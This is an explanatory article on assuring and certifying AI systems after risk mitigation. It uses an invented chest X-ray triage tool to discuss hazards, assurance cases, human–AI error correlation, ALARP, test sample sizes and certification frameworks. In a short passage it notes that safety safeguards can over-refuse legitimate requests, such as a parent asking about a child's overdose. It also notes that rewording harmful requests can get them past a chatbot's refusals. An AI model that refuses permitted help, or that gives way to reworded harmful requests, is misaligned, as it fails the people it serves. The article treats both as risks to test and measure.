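# Assuring and certifying AI systems after risk mitigation

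## What it means to assure and certify an AI system after its risks have been reduced

Assurance is the process of establishing justified confidence that a system has a stated property, such as acceptable safety in a stated use. Certification is a written statement by an independent body that a product, process or organisation meets stated requirements. Engineers in safety-critical industries used both long before anyone applied them to AI. Both are used after developers have looked for ways a system could cause harm and put mitigations in place. Mitigations are measures that make a harm less likely or less severe, such as design changes, limits on use, monitors and human checks. They rarely remove a risk altogether, so somebody has to decide whether the remaining risk, called the residual risk, is acceptable, on what evidence, and for how long that decision holds.

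### An invented hospital tool

The numbers here come from an invented example. A hospital uses software to flag chest X-rays that suggest a collapsed lung (pneumothorax), in which air has leaked into the space between the lung and the chest wall. Radiologists read the flagged scans first. The software alone misses 6% of true cases, so as a mitigation, a radiologist takes a prompt second look at every scan it does not flag.

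The hospital and the product are hypothetical, but the miss rate is realistic. RAPS's *From X-Rays to AI*, a guide to US radiology regulation, lists a real tool for the same condition, BriefCase, with a sensitivity (the share of true cases a test finds) of 94.2% on 619 test scans. The prompt second look is less typical. The US medical device regulator, the FDA (2026), cleared another such tool, CXRDetectAI, in July 2026, and scans that it doesn't flag wait for routine review.

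### From hazard to oversight

The work starts with identifying hazards. ISO's risk-management standard 14971, *Medical devices* (2019), defines a hazard as a potential source of harm and a hazardous situation as one in which people are exposed to a hazard. For the X-ray tool, the hazard is a missed finding, and the hazardous situation is a patient with a collapsed lung whose scan sits unflagged in the queue. The maker estimates the risk from the probability and severity of harm, and adds mitigations if the estimate exceeds its criteria for acceptable risk. ISO requires manufacturers to set objective criteria but lets them choose the acceptable level, so two companies can both follow the standard correctly and accept different risks.

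Once safeguards are in place, someone has to test them, usually with statistics. If a radiologist reviews the scans that a model leaves unflagged, the test should measure how many of the model's misses the radiologist catches, and how quickly, on a busy shift. Mitigations can also cause harm, and the ISO process has a separate step to check for this. For example, a radiologist who must look promptly at every unflagged scan has less time for the flagged ones. After the tests, the maker judges the residual risk, first for each hazard and then for the device as a whole, possibly using different criteria.

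The next step is to build an assurance case, which is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system has a stated property in a stated context. When the property is safety, engineers call it a safety case. *Argument-based assurance cases*, guidance from the ICO, the UK's data protection regulator, divides an assurance case into claims, arguments and evidence. For the hospital, a claim might be that the second look catches most of what the model misses. The evidence would be the results of a reading trial, and the argument would have to explain why those results carry over to a night shift. Developers can take the structure from an assurance framework, which is a published method, standard or set of rules that sets out what they must show and how. One example is AMLAS, a method for machine-learning components.

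An assessor examines the evidence, the hospital puts the tool into use, and the hospital and the maker monitor how it performs. They may return to the first step because of what they learn. The steps are ordered more by logic than by time. ICO advises developers to begin the assurance case at the start of a project. A team that starts the case after the design is frozen can only defend the safeguards it already has.

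### Who does the checking

Conformity assessment is any procedure that checks whether stated requirements are met. ISO/IEC's *Conformity assessment* (2020), the international vocabulary for the field, divides assessors into three classes by their relation to the thing being assessed. The first party is the organisation that provides it, here the maker of the X-ray software. A second party has a user's interest in it, like a hospital that runs its own trial before buying. A third party is independent of the provider and has no user's interest in it.

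Hiring an outsider does not by itself make a check independent. If a consultant carries out an internal audit on the maker's behalf and under its control, the ISO/IEC vocabulary still classes the audit as first-party work. Regulators don't fit neatly into these categories. The same vocabulary lists those who protect consumers as an example of a second party, since they represent users' interests, while ISO/IEC/IEEE's *Systems and software engineering* (2025), a vocabulary for assurance, allows that a government body approving a system may be a third party. The label matters less than a regulator's power to keep a product off the market, which a private certifier usually lacks.

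The main argument for outside assessors is that an AI system's maker, though it knows the system best, has the most to gain from a favourable assessment. Outside assessors are still scarce. The *Trusted third-party AI assurance roadmap* (2025) from DSIT, the UK's technology ministry, counts over 524 companies in the country's AI assurance market and describes third-party firms as a relatively small part of it.

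### Verification, validation, audit and the rest

ISO/IEC/IEEE define assurance as "grounds for justified confidence" that a claim has been or will be achieved. The claim can be that the system as built meets its specification, which engineers usually check through verification, or that the specification meets real needs, which they check through validation. For example, the chest X-ray software CXRDetectAI is supposed to leave every scan in the reading queue, and a tester can verify this by feeding in scans and confirming that none has dropped out. Testing whether the software finds disease in its intended patients is validation. Its maker, Neurocareai, did this with 839 chest X-rays from various parts of the US, all separate from the training data, and three radiologists supplied the reference answers. The software found 97.4% of all collapsed lungs and 91.3% of small collapses, though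 only 23 scans showed a small collapse.

Standards bodies and machine-learning developers use "validation" differently. In the ISO/IEC vocabulary, verification can confirm claims about events that have already occurred, and validation can confirm claims about an intended future use. Machine-learning developers use "validation data" to mean the examples on which they check a model during training, which is much narrower than validating a product.

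An audit gathers information about an object and evaluates it against requirements that the auditor knows in advance. In May 2026 the British certification body BSI announced in *Accelleo becomes one of first in its field to achieve AI certification* (2026) that it had audited a company supplying AI to the defence sector and certified it to ISO/IEC 42001. That standard covers an organisation's AI management system, meaning its policies, roles and procedures for controlling its work with AI. The certificate is the statement that BSI issued based on the audit.

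Certifiers also need to be checked, and this is done through accreditation, the formal recognition that a certification or testing body is competent to do its work. BSI (2025) announced on 17 November that it had been accredited for this standard by UKAS, the UK's national accreditation body, and by its Dutch counterpart, RvA. UKAS assessed BSI's competence, impartiality and consistency, not the AI of any company that BSI might later certify. The UK government's *Introduction to AI assurance* (2024) advises anyone seeking third-party conformity assessment to use a UKAS-accredited body.

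Regulatory approval is a legal permission. For example, the FDA's letter on CXRDetectAI allows the company to sell the software because the agency found it "substantially equivalent" to an earlier product, Lunit INSIGHT CXR Triage. US law calls this route "clearance" and reserves "approval" for a separate one. By contrast, Accelleo's certificate does not give any product permission to enter a market.

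For the invented X-ray tool the work would divide roughly like this:

| Activity | Who performs it | What it involves for the X-ray tool |
|---|---|---|
| Assurance | Maker, with evidence from the hospital | Showing that the model and the second look together are acceptably safe |
| Verification | Maker | Confirming that every unflagged scan reaches a radiologist's list |
| Validation | Maker and hospital | Finding out whether the arrangement catches collapsed lungs in this hospital's patients |
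| Audit | Independent assessor, or the maker's own auditors | Examining records of training, testing and complaints |
| Certification | Independent certification body | Stating that a named version meets named requirements |
| Accreditation | Accreditation body | Checking that the certifier is competent to judge such tools |
| Regulatory approval | Regulator | Permitting the maker to sell the tool for a stated use |
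| Use and monitoring | Hospital, as operator | Staffing the second look, recording missed cases and reporting them |

### What a certificate names and what it leaves open

"The X-ray tool is safe" is neither true nor false until someone specifies the software release, the measure of safety, whose scans it is used on, and whether the second look is included. ISO/IEC/IEEE define a claim as a true-or-false statement about limits on a clearly defined property, under stated conditions and for a stated time. A certificate likewise has to name an object, a version, a set of requirements and a use, because the evidence behind it applies only to that combination.

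In European medical device law, the annex *Certificates issued by a notified body* (2017) requires a product certificate to identify the device by name, model and type and to state its intended purpose. (A notified body is an assessment body that an EU member state has designated to carry out assessments required by EU law.) Each certificate may refer to only one conformity assessment procedure. The same annex of *Regulation (EU) 2017/745 of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2020) also requires a unique certificate number, the manufacturer's name, and dates of issue and expiry. A certificate for a management system identifies the organisation and the activities covered instead of a device and its intended purpose.

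It is easy to overlook that assurance covers a system only for a particular use. The FDA form for qXR-PTX-PE, another chest X-ray triage tool, limits its use to adult X-rays and two suspected findings, collapsed lung and fluid around the lung. A hospital that ran the same software on children's scans would not have the same grounds for confidence in it.

Even within its terms, a certificate does not guarantee safety. The requirements normally allow some harm. A tool required to find nine in ten collapsed lungs, for example, will still miss some patients even if it works exactly as certified. The requirements may also omit something that matters, or the assessor may have sampled the wrong records. According to ISO/IEC, a statement of conformity conveys assurance that "does not, of itself, provide contractual or other legal guarantees". The FDA letter contains a similar warning that clearance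 does not mean the agency has found the device compliant with other federal requirements.

Certification does not transfer responsibility. ISO places ultimate legal responsibility for meeting the regulations on the manufacturer, unless a regulator specifically assigns it to someone else. Anyone who modifies a device or changes its intended use without acting for the original manufacturer, and then supplies it under their own name, counts as the manufacturer of the modified device. The decision to use a device on a particular patient falls outside the standard and belongs to clinicians and patients. So if the hypothetical hospital quietly dropped its second look to save money, the certificate would be no defence. The certifier is responsible for the quality of its assessment, and it can suspend or withdraw the certificate if later checks, such as surveillance audits, show that the requirements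 are no longer met.

### Why machine learning strains certification

Older software certification assumes that engineers can write down what the system must do, trace each requirement through the design to the code, and have an independent reader check the links. *Characterisation of safety of AI technologies and AI framework* (2026), which the British consultancy Adelard wrote for the UK's nuclear regulator, explains why this fails for machine learning. A learned model gets its behaviour from training data, so in practice the data serve as the specification. Nobody can write a complete rule for what a collapsed lung looks like in every possible X-ray, and if someone could, a conventional program would probably be enough. Inspectors can still read the code that runs the model, but no line in it corresponds to a requirement such as "recognise a small collapse behind a rib".

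That makes assurance depend heavily on testing, which has its own problems. If a function is well behaved, good results at two nearby points give some reason to expect a good result between them. Adelard point out that a model's output is often a badly behaved function of its input, full of edge cases, so success on two similar scans proves little about a third. They doubt that any amount of testing could give assessors the confidence in many AI components that they expect to have in conventional software. That standard comes from nuclear engineering, and a triage tool backed up by a radiologist can meet a lower one. But the objection to extrapolating from test cases also applies in hospitals.

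An AI system's performance can change with the conditions in which it is used. The X-ray tool CXRDetectAI correctly left unflagged 97.9% of scans without fluid around the lung when they came from Samsung machines, but 81.0% when they came from Fujifilm machines. Neurocareai attributes the drop to the way Fujifilm equipment renders images, though the software raised no false alarms for collapsed lung on Fujifilm scans. This difference would probably have been hard to predict from the code. Assessors therefore ask for an operational domain, which is the set of conditions in which a system is designed, and has been assessed, to work. For CXRDetectAI, it would have to include the make of scanner.

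Updates also complicate assurance. Programmers can often confine a fix in ordinary software and retest the parts around it. But retraining a model to correct one kind of error can alter its output on every input, including those it used to get right, so Adelard conclude that developers must repeat all the testing. A model that keeps learning in service is even harder to assure, because its developer would have to show in advance that every possible change is safe. Adelard think this is infeasible in most cases and assume that learning stops before deployment. Even then, developers release new versions, and must establish whether each one is a substantial modification, meaning a change large enough that the system must be assessed again.

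Adelard recommend looking at the whole system, including people, before the AI component, because good design around a model can accommodate some of its unreliability. The invented hospital has done this with its second look. But Adelard add that human supervision works only if the person can tell when to intervene and does so in time. The radiologist is better placed than most supervisors because she can read the X-ray herself, but she knows before she opens it that the software found nothing, which could influence her judgment.

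## Testing the mitigations and judging the risk that remains

Developers have to estimate the risk again with the safeguards in place. In the invented hospital, the software misses 6% of collapsed lungs, and a radiologist checks every scan it leaves unflagged. Suppose the maker claims that fewer than 0.5% of patients with a collapsed lung are missed by both the software and the radiologist. The software's test results aren't enough to verify this, because the claim also depends on how often radiologists spot the collapsed lungs that the software misses.

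### Testing each safeguard, then the whole system

Under ISO 14971, a manufacturer has to verify that each safeguard is in place and, separately, that it works. The second look is in place if every unflagged scan reaches a radiologist promptly, and it works if the radiologist finds the collapsed lungs on those scans. According to Van Vroonhoven's *Risk management for medical devices and the new ISO 14971*, the manufacturer then estimates the risk again, compares it with criteria it wrote down beforehand, and adds more safeguards if the risk is still too high. Van Vroonhoven, who convened the standard's working group, discourages manufacturers from estimating what the risk would be without a safeguard that is always part of the design. That is sensible for a cover over a live wire, but a second look depends on staffing and can lapse, so the maker of the X-ray tool also needs to know the risk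 without it.

Manufacturers have to set acceptance criteria before they run the tests. ISO (2026), in the final draft of its guidance on applying the standard to machine learning, warns that test results could influence criteria set at the end of development. For example, a manufacturer that had just measured a miss rate of 0.7% might well decide that 0.8% was acceptable. The published version, ISO (2026), does not cover devices that use large language models or generative AI, so their manufacturers have less guidance.

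The parts of a system also need to be tested together. In *Human–AI interaction in a cancer-enriched double-reading breast screening cohort*, Sossavi, Tardy and colleagues (2026) had either a radiologist or a commercial AI tool mark suspicious areas on mammograms from 220 women. A second radiologist saw the marks and made the final decision. As first readers, the AI and the radiologists found almost the same share of cancers, 83.6% and 84.3%. But after the second reading, the pairs that began with AI had found 85.2% and the all-human pairs 90.7%. Chance could account for that gap, since there were fewer than 400 readings of cancers in total. Still, a team that tested only the first readers would have had no reason to look for a gap.

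### When safeguards fail together

The chance that both checks miss a collapsed lung is the software's miss rate multiplied by the share of the software's missed cases that the radiologist also misses. If the software misses 6% of collapsed lungs and the radiologist misses 5% independently of the software, the joint rate is 0.06 × 0.05 = 0.3%, and the maker's claim holds. If she misses 20% of the cases that the software misses, the joint rate is 1.2% and the claim fails. The claim stops holding when she misses more than about 8.3% of those cases.

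Her overall record would not show the difference. A radiologist who misses 20% of what the software misses and 4% of everything else still has an overall miss rate of 5%. The maker therefore has to measure her performance on what the software misses.

There are two reasons to expect a high figure. One is that some cases are hard for everybody. In the mammography experiment, counting human and AI first readers together, second readers missed 32 of the 52 cancers that the first reader had missed (62%), but only 13 of the 316 that the first reader had found (4%). If the misses had been independent, those two percentages would have been about the same. *An Exploration of Discrepant Recalls Between AI and Human Readers* gives some support to this explanation, reporting that masses made up 40.5% of the cancers that AI missed and 41.6% of those that human readers missed. The overlap was partial,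 since calcifications accounted for more of the human misses.

The other reason is that the software's verdict influences the person checking it. Bernstein, Atalay and colleagues (2023), in *Can incorrect artificial intelligence (AI) results impact radiologists*, asked radiologists to read the same 90 chest X-rays with and without results that they believed came from an AI tool but that the experimenters had made up. When the supposed AI wrongly called a cancer "normal", the radiologists' miss rate rose from 2.7% to between 20.7% and 33.0%, depending on how they received the result. It rose least when the tool drew boxes around suspicious areas on the scans it called abnormal. The analysis included only five radiologists and four such cancers, but it suggests that 20% is not a pessimistic guess for the invented hospital.

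Experience only partly protects people from being misled by wrong AI output. The review *Augmentation or erosion?* describes an experiment in which Dratsch and colleagues gave 27 radiologists simulated AI ratings of mammograms. When the AI rating was wrong, the share of mammograms rated correctly fell from 82.3% to 45.5% among very experienced radiologists and from 79.7% to 19.8% among inexperienced ones.

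Other evidence is more encouraging. In *Standalone AI Versus AI-Assisted Radiologists in Emergency ICH Detection*, Khoruzhaya, Sakharova and colleagues (2025) examined 3,409 brain scans from Moscow hospitals, 1,101 of which showed bleeding. Three AI tools missed 45 of the bleeds, and the radiologists, who could see the AI results, caught all 45. With only 45 cases, though, the true share of such bleeds that radiologists would miss could still be as high as about 6%. The reference answers are a bigger worry, because the experts who supplied them could see both the AI output and the radiologists' reports, and the study left out scans on which the experts could not agree. The experts were probably most likely to overlook the bleeds that both the AI and the radiologist had overlooked.

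The Moscow radiologists missed 12 other bleeds, all of which the AI had found. The maker's 0.3% excludes such errors because it counts only patients whom the software failed to flag. If radiologists in the invented hospital dismissed 1% of correct flags, another 0.94% of patients with a collapsed lung would go undiagnosed, which is nearly twice the ceiling. The maker's claim is legitimate if it states that it excludes dismissed flags, but the hospital would need to set a separate ceiling for them.

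Replacing the radiologist with a second AI model would not necessarily make the checks more independent. Adelard point out that developers can make two models differ by varying the order or selection of the training data, but the effect is unpredictable, so developers would have to test each version. Errors in the training data could still cause both models to fail.

### Hazards that safeguards add

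Making the software more sensitive reduces misses but usually produces more false alarms. The three Moscow tools raised false alarms on 293 of 2,308 scans without a bleed, about one in eight, while the radiologists made that mistake on four. Suppose the X-ray software had the same false-alarm rate and 2% of scans showed a collapsed lung. A thousand scans would then yield about 19 correct flags and 124 false ones. Staff who learn that most flags are wrong may stop responding to them quickly, a problem called alarm fatigue. False alarms can also harm patients directly. *Navigating the Spectrum*, a study of AI in chest X-rays, notes that in the worst case, a false finding of collapsed lung leads a doctor to insert a chest tube that the patient doesn't need.

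The second look has the opposite problem, because under the same assumptions only about one in 700 of the unflagged scans would show a collapsed lung, and the radiologist would spend hours finding nothing. *Reader bias in breast cancer screening related to cancer prevalence* raises the possibility that radiologists subconsciously change their threshold when AI triage changes how common disease is in their reading list. The study is about lists with more cancers than usual, but a list with almost none could presumably shift the threshold the other way. Adelard also worry that, over years, people who rely on an AI to catch mistakes will lose the skill to do the task themselves. A trial in the first month would not detect this loss of skill.

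Some safeguards stop a system from answering, and refusing can also cause harm. If the X-ray software declined to analyse poor-quality images, it might disproportionately exclude very sick patients whom staff have to X-ray in bed. A chatbot that refuses all questions about overdoses will refuse a parent whose child has just swallowed some pills. Testers therefore need to count the legitimate requests that a safeguard blocks as well as the harmful ones it lets through, and to try each request in several wordings. *Bounding the Black Box* (Levy and Perl, 2026) cites a finding that minor changes of wording make leading language models switch between refusing and complying with harmful requests 5–20% of the time.

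A safeguard can also move risk from one person to another. Under *HID's approach to ALARP decisions*, guidance from Britain's workplace safety regulator (HSE), the risk added to other people counts against the safeguard's benefit. In the hospital, that risk would fall on the patients whose scans wait during the second look.

*The Missing Link to Safe AI Homologation* (Locherer, Kordovan and colleagues, 2026) describes a process in which developers test a system in its intended environment, find conditions that trigger failures, change the design and test again until the risk is tolerable. Some of these conditions will still be undiscovered at release, and a human operator cannot make up for all of them.

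All of this belongs in what ISO 14971 calls the risk management file, which lets a reader trace each hazard to its analysis, its safeguards and the risk that remains. The file is much more useful if it also records the safeguards that the team rejected. Suppose the team considers a third look at every unflagged scan. Among 10,000 scans, 200 would show a collapsed lung. The software would miss 12 of them, and a second look that misses 5% of those 12 would leave an average of 0.6. A third look would require roughly 8,600 extra readings to find, on average, at most 0.6 more patients, so the team might reasonably reject it. The decision is less clear if the second look misses 20%, which leaves an average of 2.4 patients. If the file recorded only that a third reader was too expensive, a later reviewer would not know that the decision depended on the 5% miss rate.

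### Rules for accepting what remains

British safety law requires those who create a risk to reduce it to a level "as low as reasonably practicable", which risk specialists shorten to ALARP. HSE's *ALARP "at a glance"* gives the test from a 1949 court case, Edwards v National Coal Board. The owner weighs the risk against the money, time and trouble needed to avert it, and may stop only when these are in "gross disproportion" to the risk. According to another passage that HSE quotes, cost counts for less as the risk grows. The rule is attractive because it never treats a risk as acceptable merely for being below some number. If a cheap change to the reading list would halve the misses, the hospital has to make it.

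The weakness is that HSE (2025) do not define "gross", and suggest looking at what others did in comparable circumstances. For a new kind of AI system, there may be few comparable cases. The owner also supplies the cost estimates and has an interest in making them high. EU law uses stricter wording for medical device makers, requiring them to reduce risks "as far as possible" (BSI, *ISO 14971:2019 Risk Management for Medical Devices*, 2019).

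Judging whether an AI system's risk is ALARP also involves comparing the system with not using AI. Adelard give the example of an AI controller whose outputs are all harmless because other equipment limits them. A random number generator behind the same limits would be equally harmless, so the owner still has to show that the AI is worth having.

ISO 14971 allows manufacturers to weigh benefit against risk. Van Vroonhoven presents this as a last resort for a single hazard, when further risk reduction is impracticable. It is compulsory for the device as a whole, because many small, individually acceptable risks can add up to a large one. If the benefits do not outweigh the overall residual risk, the manufacturer must change the device, narrow its use or abandon it. This suits medicine, where refusing a helpful but imperfect device also causes deaths. But large benefits can excuse avoidable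 harms, so it matters that manufacturers reduce risk first. The people who benefit also may not be the people who are harmed. For example, faster triage helps patients whose scans the software flags, while the risk falls on the patients it misses.

Another option is to require that the system do at least as well as a human or an existing product. This rule is easy for regulators and the public to understand, and it doesn't demand a perfection that nobody else achieves. But it can be hard to choose the comparison. In the mammography experiment, one radiologist found 81.5% of cancers and correctly cleared 96.8% of healthy breasts, while another found 89.1% and cleared 90.8%. An AI tool could do better than either radiologist on one measure and worse on the other. Adelard think it unlikely that an AI system will outperform an existing solution on every input, so some group of patients can be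 worse off even when the average improves. They also note that copies of a model can all fail for the same reason, which makes a fault in widely used software harder to contain than one radiologist's bad habit.

A fixed numerical ceiling, such as the 0.5% in the X-ray example, is the easiest rule to check. Everyone knows in advance what counts as failure, and a maker can't argue away a bad result. But the number can be arbitrary, and a maker that has met it has no further reason to improve. A single figure also counts a tiny collapse that would heal unaided the same as one that could kill within the hour.

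These rules can be combined. HSE's *Guidance on ALARP Decisions in COMAH*, written for major industrial hazards, divides risks into three regions. Owners must reduce an intolerable risk almost regardless of cost. A risk in the middle region is tolerable if the owner shows that it is ALARP. For a "broadly acceptable" risk, following up-to-date good practice may be enough. For the X-ray tool, a similar combination seems better than any single rule. It would set a limit on risk that no argument about benefits can override and, below that limit, require improvements that are worth their cost.

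### How many patients a 0.5% ceiling requires

The maker can test its claim by counting. Let p be the true share of collapsed lungs that both the software and the radiologist miss. If the cases are independent, the probability of seeing no misses in n cases is (1 − p)ⁿ. The maker needs a test that an unacceptable system would rarely pass, and the usual convention is to allow this 5% of the time. Setting (1 − p)ⁿ equal to 0.05 and taking logarithms gives:

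n = ln(0.05) / ln(1 − p)

For p = 0.005 this comes to 597.6, so the maker needs to test the system on 598 patients with a collapsed lung, with no misses, to claim a miss rate below 0.5% with 95% confidence. That confidence level means that a system with a miss rate of 0.5% or more would pass the test at most one time in twenty, not that this particular system has a 95% chance of being good enough.

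If 2% of scans show a collapsed lung, finding 598 cases takes about 29,900 scans. And the zero-miss test is hard on good systems. One with a true rate of 0.3%, comfortably below the ceiling, would get through 598 cases without a miss only about 17% of the time (0.997⁵⁹⁸). Allowing one miss means adding the probability of exactly one, np(1 − p)ⁿ⁻¹, before solving for n, which raises the requirement to about 950 cases. That barely helps:

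| Misses allowed | Collapsed lungs needed | Scans needed at 2% prevalence | Chance that a system with a true rate of 0.3% passes |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 598 | 29,900 | 17% |
| 1 | about 950 | about 47,500 | 22% |
| 22 | about 6,300 | about 315,000 | 80% |

The small test does protect patients, because a system with the 1.2% miss rate would pass it less than once in a thousand attempts. But a maker whose good system has an 83% chance of failing will be tempted to try again, and the guarantee doesn't hold over repeated attempts. A system exactly at the ceiling would more likely than not pass at least once in 14 attempts. The risk management file therefore has to include failed tests. Developers of automated vehicles have the same problem, but they count miles instead of patients.

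If the software's miss rate is known to be 6%, the maker only has to show that radiologists miss fewer than 8.3% of the cases the software misses, and 35 such cases with no radiologist errors would be enough. Collecting 35 software misses from ordinary patients takes about 580 collapsed lungs, so this saves no work. Taking the misses from an archive and slipping them into a radiologist's list would be much less work, but this approach still treats the 6% as exact, and a radiologist who keeps finding collapsed lungs in a list that normally has almost none may become more alert than usual.

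### What can invalidate the result

The calculation assumes that the test cases represent the patients on whom the hospital will use the tool. Khoruzhaya and colleagues mention earlier work in the Moscow programme in which AI tools for chest X-rays and brain scans became significantly less accurate when they moved from stored images to live use. A small change in conditions can push the miss rate over the ceiling. If the joint miss rate is 0.3% on existing equipment and 4% on a new portable scanner that takes a tenth of the images, the overall rate rises to 0.67%. Adelard note that machine-learning systems are especially sensitive to such changes, which can be as gradual as the ageing of a sensor.

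The cases also have to be independent. The mammography experiment produced 1,760 paired readings from only 220 women, and a cancer that is hard to see is hard to see in every reading. If four radiologists each read the same 150 collapsed lungs without a miss, the maker has 600 readings but may not have passed the 598-case test. At worst, those readings count as only 150 independent cases, which supports a ceiling of about 2% on the miss rate.

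The figure is based on the assumption that the system, which here includes the radiologist, stays the same. A new software version or a cut in night staffing breaks that assumption. Monitoring after release should check whether the figure still holds.

Finally, the labels have to be right. If the experts who label the test scans overlook a collapsed lung, the scan counts as healthy, and the software and radiologist are scored as correct for not flagging it. If there were three such patients in a test with a perfect score on 598 cases, counting them would raise the observed miss rate from zero to 0.5%. Later CT scans or pat
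ient records would reveal some of these errors, so follow-up is worth the cost.

Adversaries are a bigger problem for random testing because they don't pick inputs at random. A failure that affects one input in a million hardly matters if inputs arrive by chance, but an attacker who finds it can use it every time. Similarly, if each rewording of a request that a chatbot should refuse had an independent 5% chance of getting through, a user who tried 20 rewordings would have a 64% chance of succeeding at least once. A random sample of ordinary users doesn't measure that risk, however large the sample is. Developers need people who search for failures, but they can't calculate a failure rate from the weaknesses those people find.

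### A proposal to fix the failure rate in public

Levy and Perl want governments to base AI certification on a maximum failure probability. They complain that the EU AI Act and other major frameworks require risk to be acceptable without giving a figure. An authority would first set the maximum, δ, and the range of input variations, ε, over which it applies. They compare this to setting a speed limit, which reflects how many accidents a society will tolerate. Developers would then use statistical tools called RoMA and gRoMA to calculate an upper bound on the system's failure rate, and the system would pass if that bound was no higher than δ. The tools need no access to the model's internals, so an outside body could repeat the test after every update.

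Separating the two decisions is a good idea, because how many missed collapsed lungs to tolerate is a value judgment that a developer should not make privately by choosing an alert threshold. The statistical stage is much weaker.

RoMA estimates how often small alterations to an input, such as an image, would cause a model to make an error. It makes many slightly altered copies of the input and records the model's highest confidence in any wrong answer for each copy. It checks whether these scores follow a normal distribution (a bell curve), transforms them if they don't, and uses the curve to estimate the error rate. gRoMA repeats this for many inputs, averages the results and adds a margin for sampling error, calculated with Hoeffding's inequality.

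But gRoMA uses only inputs that the model already classified correctly. In the hospital, the calculation would leave out the 6% of collapsed lungs that the software misses. The method usefully measures how easily small disturbances turn correct answers into wrong ones, but it does not measure the failure rate that patients experience.

RoMA's reliance on a normal distribution is also a problem. Levy and Perl's main example is an automatic braking system with a ceiling of one failure in a billion (10⁻⁹), borrowed from aviation. On a normal distribution, that is about six standard deviations from the average, too far out to check with a practical number of samples. They report that RoMA's estimates were within 0.17 percentage points of the exact values in one test on text, even though the scores were not normally distributed. That is impressive for most purposes, but an error of that size is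 more than a million times larger than the ceiling.

The units also differ, because the aviation limit is per hour and the tools estimate errors per image. A camera that takes 30 images a second produces 108,000 an hour, so one failure per billion images could mean about one failure every 10,000 hours. The braking example contains no test results, and Levy and Perl call it a proof of concept.

Hoeffding's inequality requires even more samples. To keep the margin within 10⁻⁹ at 99% confidence, a developer would need about 2.3 × 10¹⁸ samples. Even the hospital's looser 0.5% ceiling at 95% confidence would take about 59,900 cases instead of 598, because the inequality doesn't make use of the rarity of failures. Levy and Perl acknowledge that the inequality is very conservative, that their certificate would not cover attackers or inputs outside the agreed range, and that it loses its formal guarantee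 when the scores are not normally distributed.

An authority could adopt the public ceiling without these tools. For the X-ray software, it could set the ceiling at 0.5% and require a direct count of missed patients, which would include ordinary misses and wouldn't need a bell curve. But direct counting can't show that a system meets aviation's standard, because showing a failure rate below one in a billion with 99% confidence would take about 4.6 billion independent trials without a failure.

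## Choosing a framework and knowing what its certificate covers

A developer that has tested its safeguards can choose from many AI assurance frameworks. Some cover a company's procedures, while others cover a trained model, a finished product, or a product as one customer uses it. A developer that chooses the wrong one can spend months earning a certificate that its regulator and customers have no use for.

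### How to choose

Legal requirements come first, because no voluntary certificate replaces a regulator's permission or a conformity assessment where a use needs one. Companies that sell certification are not always a reliable guide to these requirements. The EU AI Act places the duty of assessment on the maker of a high-risk system, not on the organisation that uses it, and lets the makers of many such systems carry out the assessment themselves. But in *AI Governance and Assurance*, a webinar for BSI's clients, Moshayedi and Gumusbas Donida Labati (2026) stated that any provider or deployer of a high-risk AI system in the EU would have to undergo a third-party assessment.

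The developer then has to work out what the assurance needs to cover. A hospital group that buys 30 AI products from one supplier may want to know whether the supplier is well run. A hospital worried that a product will miss collapsed lungs needs evidence about that product and, because its own radiologists take the second look, about the deployment too. A company that sells only a trained model to other manufacturers needs assurance for a component, such as a safety argument built with AMLAS.

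The choice of framework also depends on who will rely on the result. A purchasing department comparing 20 bids wants a short document it can check quickly, while a hospital physicist would rather see miss rates for each make of scanner. Some readers will accept only an outside assessment. *TÜV-Organisationen bringen KI-Zertifizierung in den Regelbetrieb*, an article in *manage it*, describes a 2026 survey by Germany's TÜV testing organisations in which 55% of respondents trusted independent testing organisations to test AI reliably and 6% trusted manufacturers. The TÜV organisations sell independent tests, so they have an interest in that result, but the gap is large.

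Finally, the developer should consider what evidence it already has. Sigman (2026), in *What is AIUC-1?*, suggests that companies with mature governance start with ISO/IEC 42001, and that companies with stronger technical safeguards start with AIUC-1, a private standard for AI agents. This is practical, but a company's first certificate will then tend to cover what the company was already good at, and a buyer may have more reason to worry about the area it doesn't cover.

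The table compares the main options. Two of them are tools that developers run themselves: MISSION KI, a German quality standard for low-risk AI, and AI Verify, a testing toolkit from Singapore.

| Framework | What it examines | Who assesses | Legal force | What the assessor or developer issues | How long it lasts |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ISO/IEC 42001 | An organisation's AI management system | Independent certification body | Voluntary | Certificate | 3 years, with yearly surveillance audits |
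| EU AI Act | A high-risk AI system | The maker, or a notified body for some systems | Compulsory | Declaration of conformity, sometimes with a certificate | Up to 4 or 5 years for a certificate |
| EU medical device law | A device and its intended purpose | Notified body, except for the lowest-risk devices | Compulsory | Certificate | Until the expiry date on the certificate |
| UK nuclear regulation | A system in its place on a licensed site | The operator argues and the regulator judges | Compulsory | Safety case, no certificate | As long as the operator keeps the case valid |
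| AMLAS | A machine-learning component | The developer, with any reviewers it appoints | Voluntary | Safety argument, no certificate | As long as the argument fits the component |
| BSI AI Performance | A model and a dataset | BSI | Voluntary | Confirmation letter and report | Applies to the model tested |
| AIUC-1 | AI agents that the vendor selects | AIUC tests, and an accredited firm audits | Voluntary | Certificate | 12 months, with tests every 3 months |
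| TÜV programme | An AI system in a particular use | TÜV organisations | Voluntary | Certificate | Regular operation starts in 2027 |
| MISSION KI | A low-risk AI system | The provider | Voluntary | Test report | Applies to the system tested |
| AI Verify | A model and the developer's processes | The developer | Voluntary | Test report | Applies to the model tested |

### What an AI management system contains

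ISO/IEC 42001, published in 2023, is the best-known voluntary framework. Its requirements are in clauses 4 to 10, which Moshayedi and Gumusbas Donida Labati arrange as a cycle of planning, doing, checking and acting. The organisation decides which of its activities the system covers, and its leaders set a policy and assign responsibilities. The organisation then assesses its risks, trains staff, keeps documents and runs its AI work as planned. It checks the results, partly through internal audits, and corrects what went wrong.

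Planning includes two separate assessments. The AI risk assessment covers what could stop the organisation from meeting its objectives for AI, and the impact assessment covers the consequences for people and society. For the maker of the X-ray tool, a missed collapsed lung belongs in both. A tendency to miss more cases in elderly patients might pose little business risk, but it would be a serious finding in the impact assessment.

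The standard's Annex A lists 38 controls, which cover subjects such as data, the life cycle of AI systems and outside suppliers. An organisation doesn't have to adopt all of them. It decides how to treat each risk, chooses the controls it needs, and then checks its list against Annex A for omissions. It records which controls it has included and excluded, and why, in a "statement of applicability". Management approves the risk treatment plan and accepts the residual risk. Two companies with the same certificate can therefore have different controls, and a buyer can ask for the statement to see how they differ.

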